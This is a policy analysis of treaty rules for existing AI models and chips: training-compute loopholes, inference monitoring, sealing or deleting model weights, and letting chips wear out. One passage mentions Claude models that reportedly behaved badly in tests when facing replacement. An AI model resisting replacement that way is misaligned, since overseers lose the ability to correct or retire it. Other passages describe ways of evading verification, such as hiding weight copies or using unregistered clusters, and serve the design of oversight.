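The Commission must adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technology makes that necessary. But the Act ties the grace period for existing models to a fixed date, August 2, 2025, so lowering the threshold later would not start a new grace period. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and released in 2026 is below the threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24 in 2028, the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the extra duties, unless the Commission added a transition period. Two weeks is enough time to send a notice but very little time to set up a testing program.

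The EU rules can also release an old model from these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that systemic risk depends on whether a model matches the most advanced models, whose abilities will change over time. As more capable models appear, a provider could argue that an older one no longer poses systemic risk, even though its own abilities are the same. That approach works for a law aimed at the most advanced models of the day, but a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger should not copy it.

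### When a modified model counts as new

Under the same guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

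The Commission chose a fraction because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. Fine-tuning a large model therefore takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same documents, and a single FLOP limit would let the owner of the small model use much more data. The fraction treats both owners alike, but it would be far too high as a safety limit. For a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 2.7 × 10^25, about 270 times the MIRI post-training cap. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

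The one-third test does not apply to the original provider. The European Commission treats a company's model as the same model however much the company trains it after the first large run. This makes sense for documentation, because the provider must keep the model's file up to date anyway. But if a treaty exempted existing models and used the same definition, a developer could keep improving an old model indefinitely. The guidelines and the FAQ are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

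### Adding up small training runs

The MIRI draft caps each post-training run but has no rule for adding successive runs together. If a developer fine-tunes a pre-treaty model five times, using 4 × 10^22 FLOP each time, the draft doesn't count the total of 2 × 10^23 FLOP against the cap.

| Run | Computation in this run | Total since the treaty began | Total compared with the 10^23 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
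| 1 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^22 | 0.4 times |
| 2 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^22 | 0.8 times |
| 3 | 4 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 4 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 4 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 | 2 times |

Each run is well under the cap, but the model gets twice the permitted amount of further training. A rule that counted the total would stop the developer before the third run. Inspectors must approve runs of this size, so they might notice the pattern and refuse. But they couldn't do so if the developer kept each run below 10^22 FLOP. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can complete a run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP in under a week. Twelve such runs would exceed the post-training cap in about 11 weeks, and two years of them would add nearly 10^24 FLOP.

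Memory limits which models a small cluster can train in full. Full training often needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store the values used to adjust the weights. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 80 billion weights. For larger models, the developer could use much less memory by adding a small set of weights and training only those.

The one-third test has a similar weakness if officials apply it to each modification separately. A company could modify a model with just under a third of its training computation, then treat the result as the original for the next modification. After *n* rounds, a model that began with *C* FLOP would have almost

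C × (4/3)^n

Eight rounds would bring the total to about ten times the starting amount, and no single modification would have exceeded a third.

A drafter can prevent this by counting all the training a set of weights has received since the cut-off date, whoever did it. Each copy has to keep the total from the weights it was copied from. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an exempt model, and two companies continue from there. One adds 3 × 10^22 and the other 5 × 10^22, bringing their totals to 7 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^22. If somebody then merges the two versions by averaging their weights, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, counting the shared training once, which is over the cap.

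Better training methods complicate the count. If regulators kept the allowance at 10^23, it would buy three times as much improvement each year at threefold progress. If they simply divided it by three, a developer who had used half of it in the first year would already be over the limit in the second. One solution is to weight each run by its date. If run *i* uses F_i FLOP in year t_i and methods improve by a factor *g* each year, the rule would be

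the sum of F_i × g^(t_i) must not exceed 10^23

If *g* is 3, a run of 4 × 10^22 FLOP in year 0 counts in full. A run of 10^22 FLOP in year 1 counts as 3 × 10^22, bringing the total to 7 × 10^22. In year 2 the developer could add only about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, because each FLOP then counts nine times. Regulators would have to publish *g* at each review.

Even a complete count would miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old model's answers. The new model has its own weights, so the old model's training computation doesn't count toward it, and the new model might be more capable than its own computation suggests. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could leave distillation off the list of approved methods, but the list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

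### When running the model is the danger

All these limits assume that an exempt model is safe to run as it is. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that the exemption becomes much harder to defend if the model is dangerous, because inspectors then have to monitor inference, including on clusters far too small to train such a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model.

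The MIRI register would miss many of those clusters because it covers only clusters of more than 16 H100s. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), which 16 H100s can hold in memory with 280 gigabytes to spare. If the threshold were lowered to 12 H100s, unregistered clusters would have at most 960 gigabytes, too little for the full weights. But weights compressed to half their size would fit on seven H100s, and clusters that small are also the hardest to find.

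Inspectors could monitor inference in two ways. They could look for prohibited uses, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, but this requires reading users' requests. Many AI companies already screen requests for signs of weapons work, although Scher and colleagues doubt that the screening is comprehensive. Inspectors could instead verify that chips run only approved models, for example by rerunning a sample of requests on the approved weights and comparing the answers. This reveals less about users, but inspectors would need a way to protect the sampled requests and the weights. It also works only if a dangerous model is kept off the approved list, so its owner would lose the exemption.

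How small a cluster needs monitoring depends on the kind of harm. A person seeking help with a weapon may need only one copy of a model for a few days. Automating AI research would probably take many copies working for months, and 16 H100s have only 1/6,250 of the computing power of a 100,000-chip cluster. Barnett acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may require so much inference that only large, already monitored clusters could supply it. For those abilities, monitoring registered data centers could be enough.

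Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it into one that causes such harm. Under that definition, testers should test an exempt model both in its current form and after fine-tuning it with the full amount of computation the rule allows. If the modified version is dangerous, regulators could lower the post-training limit for a closed model. For an open-weight model, a lower limit would help only if the dangerous modification takes more computing power than an unregistered cluster can provide.

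Barnett co-wrote the MIRI draft with three others, so this argument is not independent support for its design, and the paper reports no experiments. But anyone can check the memory figures, which show that a limit designed to stop training does little to stop inference. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of dangerous models would be far less burdensome than containing them afterward, partly because nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy. The MIRI draft's exemption relies on an August 2025 judgment that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so negotiators would have to test the current ones before offering the same exemption.

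## Sealing or deleting trained models

If tests show that an existing model is too dangerous to stay in use, its owner has to withdraw it. Shutting down the service is easy. The owner must then either delete the weights or seal them, and both options depend on finding every copy.

### What withdrawing a model involves

The developer first stops running the model for users, and any cloud companies that offer it do the same. This can happen within hours and is easy to undo, so an order can require it at once and set later deadlines for sealing or deleting the weights.

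The developer then has to list the copies. Barnett points out that ordinary training creates many of them, because developers run many instances of a model on different chips and save many checkpoints. More copies of the finished model go to the data centers that serve users, to backups, and sometimes to outside testers or large customers.

An order to seal or delete only the finished weights would achieve little. A developer could delete a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP but keep a checkpoint from 95 percent of the way through the run. Repeating the last 5 percent would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 28 hours on 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The checkpoint may also be dangerous without further training.

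The order needs a rule for models built from the original as well.

| Derived model | How inspectors could recognize it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Its weights are rounded versions of the original's | Same as the original |
| Fine-tuned or merged version | Its weights usually remain close to the original's | Same as the original, unless tests show that the danger is gone |
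| Distilled model, trained on the original's answers | Training records; similar answers are only weak evidence | Test it, and withdraw it if it has the dangerous ability |

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to delete models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, cites a former commissioner's reasoning that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users.

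The order against Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever, has the most useful wording for a drafter. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines "Affected Work Product" as any model or algorithm that the company developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Everalbum had 90 days to delete all of it and confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required the company to keep something, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to describe what it kept and why. Once that requirement ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear another statement.

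Two later orders followed the same pattern. One was against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app called Kurbo. The other was against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters and had wrongly flagged customers.

| Company | Models covered | Deadline | Further duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Any built even partly with users' biometric information | 90 days | Sworn statement of deletion |
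| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Any built even partly with children's data from the app | 90 days | Sworn statement of deletion |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Any derived even partly from the facial recognition images | 45 days for the photos and videos | Within 60 days, identify everyone who received the images and tell them to delete their copies |

*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) gives the WW terms, and the FTC says a federal court approved that order on March 3, 2022. HIPAA Journal gives the Rite Aid deadlines. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC also required the company to direct third parties to delete algorithms they had developed from the images. A treaty needs a similar clause because a developer's testers and customers may also hold model weights.

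In January 2022 Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models. Mintz treats this report as showing that FTC orders lead companies to destroy algorithms, but the evidence is the company's own statement. The FTC could demand records within ten days and interview any employee who agreed, but the order did not provide for a technical search for remaining copies.

Sworn statements work better inside one country than between rival governments. An American executive who lies to the FTC risks prosecution, but a government that lies to another government does not. Everalbum also had little reason to hide its old models, because it could lawfully train new ones with users' consent. When regulators withdraw a model because it is dangerous, they also forbid equally capable replacements, so a hidden copy becomes much more valuable.

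No one ordered the most recent deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) put the number of photos at 3 million. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid in March 2026 required no deletion, but Clarifai certified to the agency on April 7 that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, and an inspector would need at least those two facts before looking for copies.

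The FTC may now be ordering deletion less often. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) quote one commissioner as saying that people view deletion as among the "more extreme measures", although all options remain open. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other enforcers and private litigants have started to ask for it.

A drafter should not copy the phrase "in whole or in part" for language models. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so most new models are trained partly on the output of older ones, and a literal reading could cover nearly all of them. The rule could instead cover only developers who deliberately collected the withdrawn model's answers for training.

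### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

An inspector can confirm that a drive no longer holds a model's weights, but can't tell from the empty drive whether someone copied them before they were deleted. A 1-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second.

Barnett warns that even if tamper-proof logs recorded every file transfer, somebody might reconstruct the weights from side channels, which are physical traces of a chip's work such as its power use. The developer has the best opportunity to do this because the chips are in its own building. Somebody may also have copied the weights elsewhere before any monitoring began.

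Finding every copy of a model is harder when there are many, even if everyone is honest. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being found, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. A copy that somebody hides on purpose is less likely to be found.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Computer scientists have developed tests in which a device proves that it has overwritten its own memory. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to clear malicious software from small devices such as wireless sensors. Their basic test has three steps:

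1. The inspector generates as many random bits as the device can store, and sends them.
2. The device writes these bits over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends all the bits back, and the inspector compares them with the originals.

Random bits can't be compressed, so a device that stores enough of them to fill its memory has no room for anything else. If it secretly keeps 20 bits of old data, it has to guess the 20 random bits it could not store, with about a one in a million chance of getting them all right.

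Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version with a short reply. The device computes a code from the random bits, using the last 128 or more of them as a key. Because the key arrives last, the device must store all the earlier bits before it can start computing. With a plain hash, it could compute the reply as the bits arrived and never store them. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the bits took about 59 seconds, and computing the code took another 28 seconds with the fastest method.

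The proof relies on several assumptions. The inspector must know how much memory the device has, because the test would not cover an undeclared drive. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) includes this in its definition, which requires the random data to be as large as the device's whole writable memory. The owner must not have modified the hardware, and a small part of the memory must be read-only so that the owner cannot alter the test program. The device must also get no outside help during the test, or it could pass the random bits to a second machine that answers for it.

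*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens the last assumption. In its protocols, the inspector sends a series of quick questions and times the replies. A device that has to get answers from a helper replies too late if its connection to the helper is relatively slow. Machines in an AI data center have very fast connections to one another, so inspectors would still have to disconnect them.

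Other researchers tried to reduce how much data the inspector has to send. In a 2011 protocol, the inspector sends only a short random value, from which the device computes enough numbers to fill its memory. The computing time grows with the square of the memory size. A faster protocol from 2014 can guarantee erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three small microcontrollers and found that none was best in every setting. With each protocol's fastest settings, erasing 8 kilobytes took between 1.3 and 29.7 seconds. For the timed protocols, they used 71 rounds of questions, enough to show that 90 percent of the memory was erased, with a one in 1,000 chance that a cheating device would pass. Showing that 99 percent was erased would have taken hundreds of rounds.

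A server with 30 terabytes of drives holds more than three billion times as much as the largest memory in these experiments, and sending that much random data takes 40 minutes even at 100 gigabits a second. A guarantee that 90 percent of the data was erased is too weak for model weights, because ten drives that each kept a different tenth of the file would together hold the whole model.

Inspectors would have to test all the machines at a site at the same time, or guard each one after its test. Otherwise the owner could move the weights to a second machine while inspectors tested the first, then move them back. The protocols aim to remove software, and Gil-Pons and colleagues note that they do not try to defeat advanced forensic recovery. Shredding a drive in front of inspectors is simpler and gives stronger evidence of deletion, and drives cost little compared with a leading model. The working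 memory of AI chips loses its contents when the power is off, so the chips can usually be kept.

### Limiting copies before they exist

For future models, inspectors could monitor a data center's outside connections from the first day of training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information in or out, to record hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. An operator who had secretly sent out weights would have to reveal them or fail the check. A separate gateway would remove signals hidden in message timing or headers.

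Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps cover only wires, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out. The taps also come too late for models that already exist.

For those models, inspectors depend more on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work alongside technical checks. These human methods are available now, but whether they work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews are likely to work less well for weights than for chips, because a secret data center needs a large staff, while hiding a copy of the weights may take only one engineer with a drive.

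No country could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. A treaty could instead define compliance as a set of actions: a signed list of copies, destruction of the listed drives, interviews with the staff who had access, and a duty to report any copy found later. If these later reports carried no penalty, an employee who discovered an old backup would have less reason to hide it.

### Splitting the key

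To seal a model, the parties first encrypt its file, which scrambles it so that only someone with the key can restore it. The key to a 1-terabyte file can be 32 bytes long. The parties then divide control of the key so that none of them can run the model alone.

Suppose the key is 7391. The United States receives four random digits, and China receives the four digits that produce the key when added to the American ones column by column, ignoring any tens.

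| | First digit | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American share | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Chinese share | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Key | 7 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The American share alone reveals nothing about the key, because each of the 10,000 possible keys matches exactly one possible Chinese share. Cutting the key in half would be less secure, since a party that knew the first two digits would have only 100 keys left to try.

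Whoever splits a key into shares knows the whole key. The parties can avoid this by encrypting the weights twice, first with a key that only the United States knows and then with one that only China knows. Opening the file then takes both keys. Either country can make the sealed copy permanently useless by destroying its own key, without having to trust the other. Losing a key by accident has the same effect.

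If the parties worry more about losing a key than about being outvoted, they can use a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, which can split a key into three shares so that any two recover it. For example, if the key is 7 and the random number is 4, the shares are the remainders when 7 + 4x is divided by 11 for x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. Each share gives a point on a line whose value at x = 0 is the key, and any two points determine the line. The first two shares show that the line rises by 4 at each step, so its value at x = 0 is 0 − 4, which is 7 when counting in remainders of 11. A party with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point.

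If the United States, China and a neutral body each held a share of the key, two of them could open the model against the third's wishes. Governments that want a veto should keep the two-key arrangement and back up their own keys.

Before sealing a model, inspectors should check that the hash of the weights file matches the one in the register. Otherwise, the developer could hand over a worthless file and keep the real model. The machine that encrypts the weights briefly holds them in readable form, so it should be isolated from every network, and its drives should be destroyed afterward while both parties watch.

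Opening a sealed model exposes it again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the sensitive data. Researchers could study a sealed model on such hardware, but it may not be secure enough against a determined government. Until it is, the parties should open a model rarely, in a guarded building, and encrypt it with new keys afterward.

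### Reasons to seal

Sealing keeps a dangerous model available for research and for use if regulators later relax the cap. A developer might also be less tempted to hide a copy if it could get the model back. Inspectors can compare a suspicious model's weights with those of the sealed original. For a similar reason, the Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required as evidence.

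Some developers have promised to keep old models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that old models are valuable to researchers and users, that models might have morally relevant interests, and that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. An order to delete a released model would force Anthropic to break this promise, but an order to seal it would not, because Anthropic did not promise to keep every model in service.

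### The risk of theft or release

The main argument for deletion is that a deleted model can't be stolen. Spies could steal a sealed model by obtaining both keys, the two governments could agree to reopen it for military use, or a future official could publish it.

Splitting the key in two reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. Suppose each half independently has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in any year. Each half then has a 9.6 percent chance of being stolen over ten years, and the chance of losing both is about 0.9 percent. If the parties replaced both halves every year and destroyed the old encrypted file, a thief would need both halves from the same year, and the ten-year chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. Thefts may not be independent, because a spy agency that can break into one vault may be able to break into another. Guards should therefore protect the encrypted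 file as well as the two halves of the key.

Deletion offers less protection when hidden copies are likely, because destroying the only known copy ends research on the model but leaves any hidden copies in place. Deletion makes most sense for a model that few people ever had access to, that inspectors monitored throughout training, and that could do extreme harm if it escaped. If a model has already spread to dozens of data centers, keeping a sealed copy adds little risk and preserves evidence.

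### Open-weight models

Deleting or sealing a model cannot withdraw it once thousands of people have downloaded it, but officials can still make it harder to obtain and use. Hosting sites can remove the file and block exact copies by their hashes. To catch slightly altered copies, the sites would also have to compare the weights of suspected variants with those of the original.

Regulators can also ban cloud companies and registered data centers from running the model, which prevents large-scale use but not use on small, unregistered clusters. If the danger comes from a particular misuse, governments may do better to protect the likely targets, for example by fixing software flaws that the model can find.

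Speed matters most when the developer has shared the weights with a limited group. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread in that case, although verifying that nobody had passed on a copy would be extremely difficult. An order to seal or delete such a model should require the developer to name every recipient within days. Rite Aid had 60 days to contact the companies that held its images, and a recipient of model weights could publish them in that time.

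## Letting old chips wear out under a replacement rule

Chips wear out, unlike model weights, so a drafter can let owners run each excess chip until it fails or reaches a set age, and require any replacement to fit under the new cap. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents when its cap falls to 60,000. It may keep running all of them, but it can't replace any until fewer than 60,000 remain, and then only up to the cap.

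Owners would probably resist this rule less than an order to destroy 40,000 working chips, because they get most of the use they paid for. But the country stays above its cap until enough chips have failed or reached the age limit.

### The battleship lists of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty applied a replacement rule to warships. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on February 6, 1922, to end a costly building race. It limited capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) by displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. The table compares what each country could keep with its limit for replacements, using the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

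| Country | Tonnage kept | Limit for replacements | Kept as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 106% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 96% |
| France (metric tons) | 221,170 | 177,800 | 124% |
| Italy (metric tons) | 182,800 | 177,800 | 103% |

The American and British totals include new ships still to come and exclude the old ships to be scrapped in exchange. Four of the five countries were above their limits, the United States only slightly, and could stay above them until their ships were due for replacement.

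The limits set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength but, according to Naval Gazing (2018), accepted 60 percent in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of the western Pacific.

The treaty named every capital ship a country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, including unfinished ones. They had six months to make each ship unfit for combat, for example by removing its guns and ammunition, and 18 months to finish scrapping it. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the total to be scrapped at over 1.6 million tons, more than the three countries kept combined.

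Britain also kept HMS Hood, which displaced 41,200 tons, 18 percent more than the treaty allowed for any new capital ship. Under the first American proposal, each of the three leading navies would have kept one ship of the newest generation, and Japan's would have been Nagato. But its sister ship, Mutsu, had entered service a few weeks earlier, and schoolchildren had donated money to build it. Japan kept both ships. In return, the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two, although they had to scrap six older ones afterward. The owner of a data center finished just before a cut-off date could likewise ask to keep it, and rival countries would want something equal in return.

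### The 20-year replacement age

Under the treaty, a country could replace a capital ship 20 years after completing it, and could start building the successor after 17. Except for ships the treaty named, no country could start a replacement until November 1931, ten years after the conference opened. The Americans had first proposed a complete ten-year stop, but negotiators replaced it with a gradual schedule, according to a 1922 report to New Zealand's parliament (National Library of New Zealand). Tables set how many ships each country had to scrap each year. A country could change the order in which it scrapped them, but not the yearly number.

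The treaty also prevented a country from keeping an old ship by leaving its replacement unfinished. If the new ship was late, work on disabling the old one had to begin within four years of the start of the new ship's construction. A chip rule could similarly require owners to retire old chips a fixed number of months after the replacements arrive, even if they haven't installed the new ones.

Britain completed Hood in 1920, so its replacement would have been due in 1940, more than three years after the treaty expired. Equipment that reaches retirement age only after an agreement expires is, in effect, permanently exempt. An AI agreement would have the same flaw if it had the five-year first term that Finke recommends and set a six-year retirement age for new chips.

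Apart from the two ships Britain began in 1922, the three leading navies started no battleships until 1937. The initial scrapping removed most of the excess, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 postponed replacements just before they were due to start, so aging had little to do with the pause. The London treaty's first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, banned new replacement ships from 1931 to 1936, though it let France and Italy build some they had not yet begun. The Washington Treaty is therefore better evidence for naming what owners may keep and banning additions than for waiting until old equipment wears out.

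### Carriers and cruisers

The treaty let each country convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, "in order to effect economy". The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, Lexington and Saratoga. They displaced about 36,000 tons each, although the limit for converted ships was 33,000. The navy justified the difference with a separate clause that allowed existing ships 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack.

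Akagi and Kaga, which Japan had converted into aircraft carriers, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, and carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war. Converting old training clusters to inference would save money, as converting the ships did. But a drafter should first check that inference is less dangerous than training, which may no longer be true if existing models can do serious harm.

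Each cruiser was limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but there was no limit on total cruiser tonnage. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the permitted size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on further limits, and the gap lasted until the 1930 treaty restricted cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A cap on the chips in one place has the same weakness without a national total, because an owner can build more sites that each comply.

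### How long AI chips last

Estimates of a chip's life range from one year to nine, partly because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Evidence | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip faults that interrupt training | 16,384 H100s training Meta's Llama 3 | about 9 per 100 chips a year |
| Chips the owner has to replace | 1,056 chips at the University of Illinois | 0.4% of A100s and 0.8% of H100s a year |
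| Time until cloud companies withdraw a chip | Nvidia's K80, V100 and P100 | about 7 to 9 years |
| Time over which owners spread the cost | Large cloud companies' accounts | about 6 years |

The shortest estimates of chip life have weak support. Shilov reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate that chips last one to three years. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cited a 9 percent annual failure rate from a Meta study and skeptics who think chips last two or three years. Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) explains that Meta had counted interruptions to training rather than dead chips. In 54 days, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. A restart fixes most memory faults, because the chip can replace a bad row of memory with a spare one.

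Better evidence comes from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 11.7 million hours of chip operation there. Despite many errors, the machines were available more than 99 percent of the time. By Zeoli's count, the operators replaced only six chips: four of 448 A100s in 895 days, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days.

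The rates are imprecise because so few chips were replaced. The 95 percent intervals are 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year for the A100s and 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100s. The chips were also busy only about half the time, and five months of data on H100s is weak evidence about their failure rate in the sixth year. Goedecke cites a rougher account of a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six years, or under 4 percent a year. So an assumed loss of 10 percent a year is high.

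Owners usually retire chips for economic reasons before they fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more computing per watt, so in a data center with limited power, an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use more profitably. But by Zeoli's figures, six-year-old A100s still rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029. Under a cap, replacements would be scarce, so owners would have even more reason to keep such chips, as happened with the exempt power plants.

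A chip's accounting life makes a poor legal retirement age because the owner chooses it. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profits without changing the chip. Amazon extended its servers' accounting life from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

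The investor Michael Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears are overstated (Fortune, 2025). Neither argument establishes how long a chip can physically run, so a treaty should set its own age limit, counted from the date of manufacture. If the limit were counted from installation, owners could extend a chip's legal life by keeping it in storage.

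### Whether wear is fast enough

In the example at the start, the country's stock takes 4.8 years to fall from 100,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents if it loses 10 percent of its chips a year. At the rate Delta's operators replaced H100s, it would take about 62 years. The rule should define failure precisely, because counting every chip fault as the end of a chip's life would make the stock shrink about ten times as fast.

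Meanwhile, better training methods let the surviving chips produce more capable models. If a share *w* of the stock disappears each year and methods improve by a factor *g*, the training work the stock can do, measured by the methods of the starting year, changes each year by a factor of

(1 − w) × g

With a 10 percent loss and threefold progress, the factor is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. To hold it at 1, the yearly loss must be

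w = 1 − 1/g

| Share of chips lost each year | Yearly change at threefold progress | Yearly change at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.98 times | 5.95 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| 67% | no change | 2 times |
| 83% | half | no change |

With threefold progress each year, a country with 90,000 chips could keep only 30,000 after one year and 10,000 after two. Chips don't wear out nearly that fast, so an agreement that requires such cuts has to set quotas with fixed dates.

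Adding a retirement age does little at first because most chips are young. If the stock doubled each year before the cut-off date, half of it is less than a year old on that date. The next table assumes that owners must retire every chip at six years, none fail earlier, nobody adds replacements, and methods improve threefold a year.

| Years after the cut-off | Share of the stock still running | What it can produce, compared with the full stock at the start |
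|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.98 times |
| 1 | 97% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 88% | 24 times |
| 5 | 50% | 122 times |
| 6 | none | nothing |

A retirement age of three years would keep the peak to about five times the starting level. It would also force owners to retire half the stock in the third year, so they would need time to prepare.

If the rule counts chips instead of computing power, replacements can add more computing power than wear removes. Gulf News reports that Nvidia's Rubin has 7.5 times the performance of its predecessor, Blackwell. If an owner replaced a tenth of its chips in a year, one for one, with chips 7.5 times as fast, its total computing power would rise by 65 percent. The Washington Treaty counted tons instead of ships, and a chip rule should likewise count H100-equivalents instead of chips.

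### Repairs and upgrades

Under the Washington Treaty, countries could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to a ship they kept, but most could not give it bigger guns. A chip rule similarly needs to distinguish between keeping a machine running and making it more powerful.

| Change | Effect | Where it appears | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a chip or replacing a bad row of memory with a spare | Restores normal operation | The chip's error log | Allow |
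| Replacing a fan, power supply or cable | Keeps the server running | Parts orders and maintenance records | Allow, without resetting the chips' age |
| Replacing the chip | Restores lost computing power | New serial number; destruction certificate for the old chip | Allow only if the total fits the cap |
| Adding memory | Lets the cluster hold larger models | Parts orders and inspection | Count the cluster again |
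| Installing faster links | Makes large training runs more practical | Orders for switches and cables; traffic measurements | Require approval, or end the exemption |
| Improving the software | Gets more useful work from each chip | A standard test that inspectors repeat | Limit the chips' speed if the gain is large |

Spare parts need their own rule because an owner can combine parts from several broken machines into one that works. The MIRI draft bans salvaging or reselling components from broken chips unless the technical body authorizes it. A looser rule could let owners reuse fans and power supplies but require them to destroy the processors. The age limit should be tied to the processor's serial number, or an owner could replace everything around an old processor and register the result as new.

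Adding memory to an H100 is hard because its fast memory is in the same package as the processor. Gaming cards have separate memory chips, which a skilled workshop can replace with higher-capacity ones. The draft's registration threshold covers memory as well as speed, so upgrading the cards in a small cluster this way could put it over the threshold.

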